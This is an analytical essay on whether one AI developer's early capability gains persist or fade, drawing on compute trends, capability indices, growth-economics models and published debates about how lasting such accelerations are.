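# Whether one developer's acceleration of AI progress persists or washes out

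## What it means for one developer's gain to persist or wash out

Several companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and sometimes one of them reaches a new capability months before anyone else would have. That capability arrives sooner, but the effect on later advances is less clear. They may also come sooner, because everyone now builds from a higher starting point, in which case the gain *persists*. Or progress may slow until it returns to the path that chip supply and investment would have set anyway. The gain has then *washed out*, meaning that by some later year the early advance no longer affects when new capabilities arrive.

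The question comes up mostly among people judging whether a developer motivated by safety should build frontier models. Such a developer hopes to do safety work that it could not do without building them. If its work also speeds up AI progress, the amount of harm depends on how many of the months gained persist until dangerous systems arrive.

### What moves the frontier

The *frontier* is the highest capability any developer's AI has reached at a given time. Much of its advance comes from *compute*, the computing power developers use to train, test and run their models. The AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. This is growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

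Developers also find better methods, which give more capability from the same compute. This is called *algorithmic progress*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that it cuts the cost of developing a model to about a third of what it was a year before, through new training techniques and better data.

Investment pays for both, and skilled people turn it into working systems. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* links large advances in performance to exponentially larger investments and inputs. Progress also affects those inputs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from a group that studies how AI may develop, lists several ways this happens: AI tools speed up research, revenue from AI pays for larger training runs, and a developer with an impressive system finds it easier to hire. One developer's gain may therefore attract investment that would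 otherwise have come later.

A developer controls some of these inputs much more than others. A clever team can find a training method a year early, but it has much less control over when a chip factory opens. The philosopher Ord described the general form of this problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), which is about civilisation as a whole, not AI. If a burst of faster progress moved science, the economy and social norms all a year ahead, Ord expects they would stay a year ahead after the burst ended, because all later progress would also come a year earlier. If only some domains moved ahead, the others might hold them back. One developer's breakthrough is a partial advance like this, and much of the dispute is about how tightly the parts that did not advance constrain the part that did.

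### How researchers track it

Measuring a gain in months requires a scale on which capability rises with time. A single test, or *benchmark*, works poorly because models soon score near the top of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one numerical scale. The method can link old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones because developers and testers have run many models on several of the same benchmarks. The result is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which Epoch AI computed from 41 benchmarks in mid-2026.

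The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores carry meaning. Epoch AI intends a ten-point step to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174, five points above the previous one, which is about four months of progress at that pace. Because the index is built from benchmarks, it shares their faults. A developer can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and the score then overstates what the model can do.

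The other common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled contractors on software tasks and then gives AI agents the same tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each agent's results to find the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. When the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

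This measure has started to fail at the top of its range. In May 2026 METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in November its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described those capabilities as getting harder to measure as well. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the distance in months between two models unchanged. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time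 horizons*, found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, so equal multiples do not always represent equal amounts of progress.

### Acceleration and persistence

*Acceleration* is how many months earlier the frontier reaches a milestone because of a developer's work. If the milestone would arrive on date D₀ without that work and arrives on date D₁ with it, the acceleration is D₀ − D₁. *Persistence* is the share of the initial acceleration that remains at a later milestone.

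Suppose a developer reaches a capability in December 2026 that was otherwise due in June 2027, an acceleration of six months. Suppose also that a harder milestone would have come in January 2030 if the developer had done nothing.

| Persistence | Months still present | Harder milestone arrives | Time needed from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gain persists) | 6 | July 2029 | 31 months |
| 0.5 (half persists) | 3 | October 2029 | 34 months |
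| 0 (gain washes out) | 0 | January 2030 | 37 months |

The last column shows how long the field takes to get from the easier milestone to the harder one. Without the developer, it would take 31 months, from June 2027 to January 2030. If the developer's gain persists, it still takes 31 months, but if the gain washes out, it takes 37. Anyone who expects a wash-out therefore has to explain what slows progress after the jump, and anyone who expects full persistence has to explain why progress doesn't slow.

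A figure for persistence means little without a date, because a gain could be nearly intact after one year and gone after five. The figure can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, allows that people might speed up progress permanently as well as temporarily. If an early success had that effect on AI, later milestones would arrive early by more than the original six months. AI Impacts mentions that frightening capabilities may turn companies or governments against further development. A strong enough reaction could make later milestones arrive later than they would have otherwise.

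### Catching up, or resuming at the old rate

The AI Impacts essay is about the opposite case, in which a developer stops for a while, and about *overhang*, the capability that developers have not yet reached but could reach quickly with the resources they already have. Suppose a leading developer halts its larger training runs for six months and then resumes. In one simplified model, the developer quickly climbs back to an underlying curve of progress, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, and every later milestone comes six months late.

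The two models also apply in reverse, to a developer that moves early. If an underlying curve governs progress, the developer can get ahead of the curve for a time, but the next step has to wait until the chips and money for it exist, so the gain washes out. If progress continues from wherever it stands, a six-month gain persists.

A pause and an early advance are only partly mirror images, though. During a pause, unused chips and other people's published methods accumulate, and they can speed up work when it restarts. Nothing comparable pulls the frontier back after an early advance, because nobody forgets how the new system works. The frontier can return to its old path only if progress stops or nearly stops until that path catches up. A pause could therefore cause little lasting delay even if early advances largely persist.

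AI Impacts puts the truth "somewhere in the middle" of its two models and does not claim to know where. One of its questions is how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been hardly any weaker, then compute determines the pace of progress, and developers can match that pace whenever they have the chips. If it would have been much weaker, then a good part of GPT-4's capability came from methods and experience gained between 2018 and 2023, and a developer that gains experience early has an advantage that chips alone would not provide.

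The essay leans towards the view that experience matters. It argues that a team would do better on a run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations if it had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Together with the feedback loops, this makes a full return to an underlying curve less realistic. That is a reason to expect some persistence, but the argument is based on how research works rather than on measurements, and it gives no numerical estimate.

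### Lead, frontier and arrival date

A developer's *lead* is the number of months it is ahead of its rivals. It can differ widely from acceleration, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose the developer in the example reaches its capability in December 2026, and a rival studies the product and matches it in February 2027. The lead lasts two months. Without the developer, the rival would have reached the capability in June, so the acceleration is six months. When the lead ends in February, the frontier is still at least four months ahead of where it would have been.

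A developer's lead can also overstate how far it has brought the frontier forward. If it built a six-month lead by hiring people who would otherwise have worked for the rival, it might have brought the frontier forward by only two months, because the rival would have been almost as quick with those people on its staff.

Published scores measure a developer's lead much better than they measure how much it accelerated progress. In Epoch AI's list of ECI record-holders, OpenAI's o1 took the record in December 2024 with about 143 points, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it less than four months later, at the end of March 2025, with about 145. The frontier did not drop when OpenAI lost the record, and the scores don't show how high it would have been if OpenAI had never built o1.

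Six months of acceleration at the frontier might bring a dangerous capability forward by six months, by less, or not at all. The ECI measures the frontier with a general score, but a particular danger may depend on one skill, such as breaking into computers, that runs ahead of or behind that score. It may also depend on who has the skill. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. The timing of a threat like this depends on when freely available models become good enough, which can be well after the frontier has passed the same point.

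### Inferring the world without the developer

D₁ is the only one of the two dates defining acceleration that can be observed. D₀ is the date in the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the developer or action being judged, and it cannot be observed because nobody can rerun history without that developer or action.

Better measurement of what actually happened does not close this gap. METR estimated that benchmark progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI assistance probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Even if the cause were known, the estimate would measure Anthropic's speed and would not show what the other developers would have done in its absence.

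Analysts usually extend an earlier trend to substitute for the missing date. That trend already includes every previous developer's breakthroughs, so it does not show what progress would have been without them. For reasoning models, the estimated acceleration therefore depends heavily on interpretation. Since their release, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. Someone who treats the slower trend as the counterfactual will credit OpenAI with an enormous acceleration, while someone who thinks rivals were a few months from the same idea will credit it with only those months. The scores are consistent with both interpretations. A single result is even weaker evidence. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is "just one data point".

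Formal models can supply the missing date, but only by assuming how progress responds to compute, methods and money, which is most of what the parties disagree about. The alternative is to look at historical cases. AI Impacts suggests that the ideal case would be a technology with something like training compute, which grew steadily until an outside event stopped it, so that one could see what happened when growth restarted. It doubts that any such case exists. We therefore have to use episodes from AI's own short history, each of which also happened only once.

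## The case that the gain washes out

People who expect the gain to wash out think computing power sets the pace of AI progress, and an early breakthrough only uses up a discovery the field would have made anyway. A standard equation from growth economics turns this argument into an estimate of how fast the gain fades, but the estimate depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

### Methods that wait for hardware

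Researchers usually assume that a better method cuts the compute needed for a given result by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing newer components of small language models with older ones, training each version, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. All the newer components together saved less than tenfold, while an earlier estimate had put the total saving from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

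Most of the missing saving appeared when the team varied the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, which was far below that of the largest, the team estimated that the switch to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. That switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together account for 88% of the saving the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

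A team that had found the transformer several years early would therefore have gained much less from it, because its training runs would have been small. It might not even have recognized the transformer's value. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method that helps only at scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so a shortage of compute hinders discovery as well as use. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the 2023 figures come from extending the trend far beyond that size. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and covered methods only up to 2023, before the first reasoning models.

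An appendix by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives an extreme version of the idea. Let A be the quality of methods and T the training compute, and let capability equal min(A, T) · T. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute catches up. If a developer doubles A when A and T are equal, capability doesn't change. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about nine months to double, and the improvement doesn't count in full until then. Rivals have had those nine months to find the same method. The appendix offers this as an illustration, with the caveat that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs, and might look for different methods under a lasting shortage of chips.

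There is also evidence that discovery needs less compute than this suggests. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half of them would have been possible under a very strict cap, such as the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the requirement doubled each year, which is slower than the recent growth in AI computing capacity. However, a count of innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, and a method that takes little compute to invent may still need a large run before it is very useful.

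When a method depends on hardware, the gain from finding it early washes out only if someone else would have found it before the hardware was available. If nobody else would have found it and its advantage grows with compute, the gain gets larger every year.

### Discoveries that someone else would have made

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. OpenAI researchers were working on it by 2017, when language models were too weak for it to matter commercially, and by the end of 2022 it was part of ChatGPT. People who expect such gains to wash out see RLHF as a typical case. They argue that once models were good enough to sell, every developer had a strong reason to make them follow instructions, and several teams would have looked for a way to do it. On this view, the discovery was *overdetermined*,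 meaning it had more than one sufficient cause, so removing one would not have prevented it.

More people search for an idea as its value rises, so an early discovery tends to add the years in which a method is least useful. Suppose other teams, if they had not already found a method, would have had a 20% chance of finding it in the first year after its early discovery, a 50% chance in the second and an 80% chance in the third. The probability that the field would still have lacked the method is then 80% after one year, 40% after two and 8% after three. These invented figures show how a gain could stay mostly intact for a year and then mostly disappear over the next two.

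The argument's weak point is that people can easily say of any discovery, after the fact, that someone else would have found it. Developers could have replaced part of RLHF with cruder methods, such as training a model to imitate well-written answers. It is much less clear whether a chatbot built that way in 2022 would have been good enough to attract the same attention.

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, took the reasoning much further in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. Mechanize argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. Its example from AI is GPT-4. Judging from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia, the compute to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Drago quotes the essay at length in *Technocalvinism* to rebut it.

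A two-year delay is short in the history of technology but long compared with the gains in dispute here. If the hardware allowed GPT-4 in 2020, a developer with the right methods might have built it up to two years early. The example doesn't show that later models would then have arrived on their original dates. Even if inventions come in a fixed order, they could all arrive six months sooner.

Drago, who co-founded an AI company, answers with technologies that did not arrive when expected. Mesoamerican societies put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. He adds that Google did not maximise its profit by publishing the transformer, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. These cases are a good reply to the claim that inventions follow automatically once the conditions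 exist. But the claim that matters for persistence is about a field where several rich companies pursue the same goal with similar chips. The cases answer that claim less well, since ancient builders had no such competitors.

### Rivals who race regardless

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks most of those companies would try just as hard if the developer being judged were absent. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He therefore rejects the common picture in which every company would like to slow down and speeds up only because the others do. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, these companies would welcome the better odds of winning and find it easier to hire.

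Karnofsky then considers a larger withdrawal, in which everyone who shares his view of the danger stays away from AI companies. He expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would take up the investment and much of the talent. If he is right, other companies would use most of a safety-minded developer's chips for similar work if that developer didn't buy them, and the field's total effort hardly depends on that developer.

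Karnofsky has a financial stake in Anthropic, which the interview discloses, and he bases the prediction on his judgement of the other companies rather than on data. The prediction also falls short of a full wash-out, because even a slightly slower pace adds up over time. If progress ran 5% slower for five years, the field would end up about three months behind. Karnofsky would prefer slower progress, all else equal, but defends working at Anthropic because he thinks the benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up progress.

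### Fewer easy discoveries later

Discoveries also tend to get harder as a field uses up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. If one developer makes the easy discoveries early, it and everyone else are left with the harder ones.

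A part of a system that has not improved can also limit the gains from improving another part. In one of the economists' models, a training process has two necessary steps, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. If both steps cost the same, making one twice as efficient lowers the total by a quarter. Making that step free lowers the total by half, and no further work on it can help. A developer whose breakthrough affects only one step would get a burst of progress and then stall until somebody improved the other.

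### How fast the gain would decay

The economist Charles Jones put diminishing returns of this kind into an equation for research in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply his model to AI. With research compute as the only input, it reads:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · K^λ

Here A is again the quality of methods, K is the compute the whole field uses for research, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra compute helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling research compute makes progress about 41% faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvement becomes as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, θ · A^(−β) · K^λ. When β is above 0, this rate falls as A rises, so research compute has to keep growing to hold the rate steady.

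To see what happens to a one-off gain, multiply both sides of the equation by β · A^(β−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of A^β:

d(A^β)/dt = β · θ · K^λ

The right side no longer contains A. Now suppose a developer suddenly improves the field's methods. A^β jumps by some amount, and afterwards it rises at exactly the same speed as it would have risen without the jump. The difference between the two worlds therefore stays the same size. But K grows at a steady rate g, so the speed at which both worlds add to A^β grows at the rate λg, and they cover that fixed difference in less and less time. To a good approximation:

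months remaining after t years = months gained at first · e^(−λgt)

half-life = ln 2 / (λg)

The jump is a fixed batch of research done in advance. The field might need six months to do that research with today's chips, and three months with the chips available in a year and a half. Once the field could do it in a week, having done it early saves only a week.

If research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have since 2024, then g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If λ is 0.5, the half-life of a gain is 0.69 / (0.5 × 0.92), or about 1.5 years. A six-month gain then shrinks to about three months after a year and a half and to about six weeks after three years.

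The value of λ in this example is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table gives the half-life in years for other values. Its last row uses the faster growth rate of 3.3-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite for total AI computing capacity.

| Yearly growth in research compute | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
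| 3.3-fold | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

We can't determine λ from the history of steady progress. Under steady growth, methods improve at the rate λg/β, so we can infer only the ratio of λ to β. Cunningham and colleagues put that ratio at about 1, because methods and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. But a ratio of 1 is consistent with both λ = β = 0.25 and λ = β = 1, and the half-life differs by a factor of four between those two cases.

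In the equation, progress slows after an early success because the field has already made the easier discoveries. Immediately after the six-month jump in the example, methods improve about 20% more slowly than they would have on the undisturbed path. This shortfall then shrinks along with the gain. The frontier keeps advancing throughout, and the gain never quite reaches zero.

The result also depends on compute continuing to grow. If K stayed constant, the batch of research would always take six months, and the whole gain would persist. The prediction that the gain washes out within a few years therefore applies only when the supply of chips is growing rapidly. The equation also treats the field as a single team that builds on the new method immediately, but a real developer may keep the method secret for some time.

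### What compute growth implies for time horizons

The same equation underlies a forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its methods. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of training compute plus that of methods. In the Jones equation, methods eventually grow at λ/β times the growth rate of the compute spent on experiments. If developers increase training and experimental compute at the same rate, it follows that:

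growth rate of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the three researchers infer that γ has been constant. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

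They tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with nearly the same methods. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers used their compute. The curves flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

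The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. It puts a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task in 2033, whereas the simple trend suggests 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model changes little, since halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

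Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model rules out a period in which AI systems speed up research without more compute. Strict proportionality also fits poorly with 2026, when progress sped up without faster growth in compute.

Their forecast supports the view that compute determines the rate of progress, but it does not show that one developer's gain washes out. The proportionality concerns growth rates. A field that jumped ahead by six months and then grew at its old rate would still satisfy it, and would stay six months ahead of its earlier path permanently. The seven-year delay comes from a years-long slowdown in compute, which is very different from the loss of one developer's discovery.

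The researchers ignore the time methods take to return to steady growth after a disturbance, because they put the half-life of that return "on the order of months". A developer's one-off gain is such a disturbance, so it washes out at the same rate, λg. Their half-life agrees with the right-hand column of the table, where λ is 1 and compute grows fast. But it comes from the equation and the growth of compute, and nobody measured it by watching a gain disappear. If compute growth slows as they project, early gains will last longer.

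### If success brings more compute

The most serious objection to the model is that it holds K fixed, even though a successful developer can spend its new revenue and investment on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in one of their models and consider it obvious that the loop already operates inside individual companies. Drago traces the current investment boom to the release of ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI did not expect to succeed.

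The equation can accommodate the objection. Suppose a developer's success moves the field's whole schedule of research compute forward by s months. Methods eventually follow the compute, so the gain no longer shrinks to zero. It shrinks to s:

months remaining after t years = s + (months gained at first − s) · e^(−λgt)

If a six-month gain brings compute forward by two months, about four months of the gain remain after a year and a half and three after three years. The total then falls slowly towards two months, a persistence of one third. Moving the compute schedule forward by two months requires roughly a sixth more research compute at every later date, which is a large effect for one company to have on the whole field.

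People who expect a wash-out can reply that one company can gain chips without the field gaining any. The company-level loop assumes that a successful developer can buy more chips without much effect on their price. When factories are already selling everything they make, its extra purchases leave fewer chips for its rivals, and K does not change. This reply holds as long as supply cannot respond. But high prices and eager investors give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and if one developer's success caused them to build earlier, s would be above zero.

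AI systems that do research raise a related difficulty, because better methods then increase research effort even when the number of chips is fixed. This changes the exponent on A in the equation, but the half-life doesn't depend on that exponent, so the gain, measured in months, fades as fast as before. However, more progress can happen before it fades. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9%. It relies on a speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high, but they expect the figure to rise. If it passed 15% a year and a half after a six-month gain, about three months of the gain would remain. Several generations of models might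 then follow in quick succession, each arriving nearly three months early.

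## The case that the gain persists

People who expect the gain to persist doubt that the supply of chips and money grows independently of AI progress. In the Jones model, an early discovery loses its value because research compute grows over time regardless of what AI can do. In practice, companies buy chips because of what AI can already do, and researchers start from the best methods they know. If the inputs depend on capability in this way, an early advance brings them forward too, and the field stays several months ahead of where it would have been.

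### Why every later date moves by the same amount

The simplest model of this view lets the rate of progress depend only on the field's present state. Let C be capability, and let f be any function that gives a positive rate of progress at each level of C:

dC/dt = f(C)

The date does not appear on the right-hand side. To find how long the field takes to get from level a to level b, add up the time it spends at each level in between:

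time from a to b = ∫ₐᵇ dC / f(C)

The answer depends on a and b, and it makes no difference when the field sets out from a. Now suppose that one developer suddenly lifts capability to the level due m months later. The field skips a stretch that would have taken m months, and every stretch after that takes as long as it would have anyway. Every milestone beyond the jump therefore arrives exactly m months early, whatever f is, and persistence stays at 1. (A milestone inside the skipped stretch arrives on the day of the jump, so it gains less than m.)

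This undercuts one of the arguments for a wash-out, because it means that harder discoveries alone do not erase a gain. If discoveries get harder as the field uses up the easy ones, f falls as C rises, and progress after the jump is slower than it would have been on the same date without the jump. But without the jump, progress would have slowed just as much when the field reached the same level m months later. In the Jones model, the gain fades only because compute is growing at the same time.

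Suppose a field's capability doubles every four months, and one developer achieves an extra doubling overnight. Without it, the field would have reached 64 times its starting level after six doublings, in month 24. Now it needs only five more doublings and gets there in month 20. Every higher level also arrives four months earlier.

Progress could also speed up further progress more strongly, for example with dC/dt = C². The solution is C = 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T, a *blow-up* in mathematical terms. In reality, something would stop the growth before then. If the blow-up is due in month 36, C starts at 1/36 and would normally reach 1/30 after six months. If a developer raises C to 1/30 at the start, this six-month jump again brings the blow-up forward by exactly six months, to month 30.

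The table shows capability in both examples as a multiple of its starting level.

| Month | Doubling, no jump | Doubling, with jump | C², no jump | C², with jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 24 | 64 | 128 | 3 | 6 |
| 29 | 152 | 304 | 5.1 | 36 |

Acceleration is measured by how much earlier the field reaches a given level of capability. In the C² example, the jump lets the field reach every later level six months earlier. This lead stays constant even though the difference in capability on a given date grows. The jump raises capability by only 20% at first, but the field has twice the capability it would otherwise have had by month 24, and seven times as much by month 29.

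### Whether small early gains compound

Some people who worry about acceleration believe the shift in dates grows too. The best-known version of the argument is *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety start-up Conjecture. It was a reply to safety researchers who thought work that also improved capabilities did little harm, because others would soon have done the same work.

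Conjecture first argues that nobody should assume others would soon have made the same advance. Good ideas are adopted quickly only when enough well-informed people are looking for them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea could seem obvious to its discoverer and still go unused elsewhere. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the post, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread widely, and AI companies trained models to use it only after that.

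Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, rejected this example. He thought the technique became popular around when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on the pace of progress. If he is right, chain-of-thought prompting is another method that had to wait for larger models. Conjecture's general point about thin competition is more convincing for the years before ChatGPT than for 2026, when several rich companies are looking for the same improvements.

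The second answer is that early gains compound. Conjecture argues that progress often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until a line of research runs out, and that a small increase near the start of the curve makes a large difference later. In a hypothetical graph in the post, a small early increase makes the first lethal AI system arrive much sooner.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the increase in the graph was large. It equaled between a third and a half of all the time left before the catastrophe, so one group would have had to make as much progress as everyone else combined would make in that time. The large shift at the end of the graph came from this large jump at the start. Shah advised estimating how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the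 same progress now, and treating that as the whole acceleration. One reply called exponentials "memoryless". Moving an exponential to where it would have been in a year makes each later milestone exactly one year earlier. The S-curve gives the same result, because its rate of progress also depends only on the level it has reached.

Conjecture replied that the graph was meant only to remind people that effects compound, and gave another example. If a discovery brings in $2 billion of extra investment now, and investment grows by 20% a year, the field will have far more than $2 billion extra after ten years. That is true, but filling in the remaining numbers supports Shah. If the field invests $10 billion a year, the extra $2 billion takes it to $12 billion, which it would have reached a year later anyway. After ten years it invests about $74 billion instead of $62 billion. The gap has grown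 to about $12 billion, but the field is still one year ahead.

The example does show that a fixed amount of money brings the field forward by more months while the field is small. If the same $2 billion arrived ten years later, when the field was already investing $62 billion, it would bring the field forward by only about two months. Shah questioned whether a discovery would be worth the same amount at both times, and it might not be. For example, a method that raises investment by 20% whenever someone finds it would bring the field forward by a year in either case.

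Another commenter agreed that the exponential model didn't support a larger shift in dates, but suggested that a hyperbolic one might. The C² example is hyperbolic, and the shift doesn't grow there either. No choice of f makes the shift grow, so anyone who believes in a larger one has to argue that the developer's success changes f itself.

Conjecture's warning about many people reasoning in the same way is more convincing. If a dozen groups each bring the field forward by two weeks, and each dismisses its own effect as negligible, the field ends up about six months ahead. This total assumes that each gain lasts, even when years separate the contributions. If gains wash out, the early ones will have mostly faded by the time the later ones arrive.

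### What would bring the other inputs forward

The result about dates holds only if the field's whole state jumps ahead. A developer that finds a method early moves only part of that state if chip factories keep to their old schedule. In the Jones model, a six-month gain persists in full only if the developer's success also brings the field's research compute forward by six months. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the field would need about 58% more of it at every later date than it otherwise would have had.

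The case for persistence therefore depends on how strongly other people react to a success. They can react in several ways:

- **Competitors** learn that an approach works and that customers will pay for it, which saves them from testing alternatives. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards more powerful models.
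- **Talent** moves into the field. People who start learning the work a year earlier have an extra year of experience from then on.
- **Revenue and investment** pay for larger training runs and more chips. ChatGPT is the usual example, though people disagree about how much of the later investment it caused.
- **Pressure to release** leads companies to launch products sooner, which then earn revenue and show rivals what is possible.
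- **AI systems that do AI research** get better when capability rises, so a more capable model helps developers build the next one faster.

The pressure to release can affect even a company whose leader wants to go slower. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. A week later, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The report relies on three unnamed sources. It concerns a launch date and doesn't show that Anthropic trained any model sooner than it otherwise would have.

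A complete wash-out also requires strong assumptions. One commenter under Conjecture's post argued that an early advance has no lasting effect only if someone else would almost certainly have made it eventually. In the meantime, nobody could spend more because of an impressive demonstration or learn anything useful from having the better system for longer. The commenter imagined a button that instantly produces half of the research still needed for advanced AI, after which all research stops until the old schedule has caught up. Real developers don't stop after a success, and their investors and rivals don't ignore it. This is a good reason to think that persistence is above zero, but a much weaker reason to think that it is 1, because the argument would hold equally well if these reactions were worth one or two months of compute.

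### An estimate of three to five months

In 2023 a commenter tried to quantify these reactions in an online exchange with Karnofsky, who had listed a successful, careful AI company among the ways to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer and led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared.

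The commenter reasoned that OpenAI had almost no other competition. Google had not been a serious rival for about seven months, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed with ChatGPT for longer, and then with a plainer version of GPT-4. Most of the estimated three to five months came from the belief that both products would have launched later. Karnofsky agreed that the effect existed but thought it was small, because a field with many players would face plenty of competitive pressure whatever any one of them did.

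The estimate implies a very large speedup. If progress that took nine months would have taken 12 to 14 months without Anthropic, then one company made the whole field 33% to 56% faster. Anthropic only began offering its own model to the public during those months. It is more plausible that a rival's plans affected a few launch dates than that they sped up research this much.

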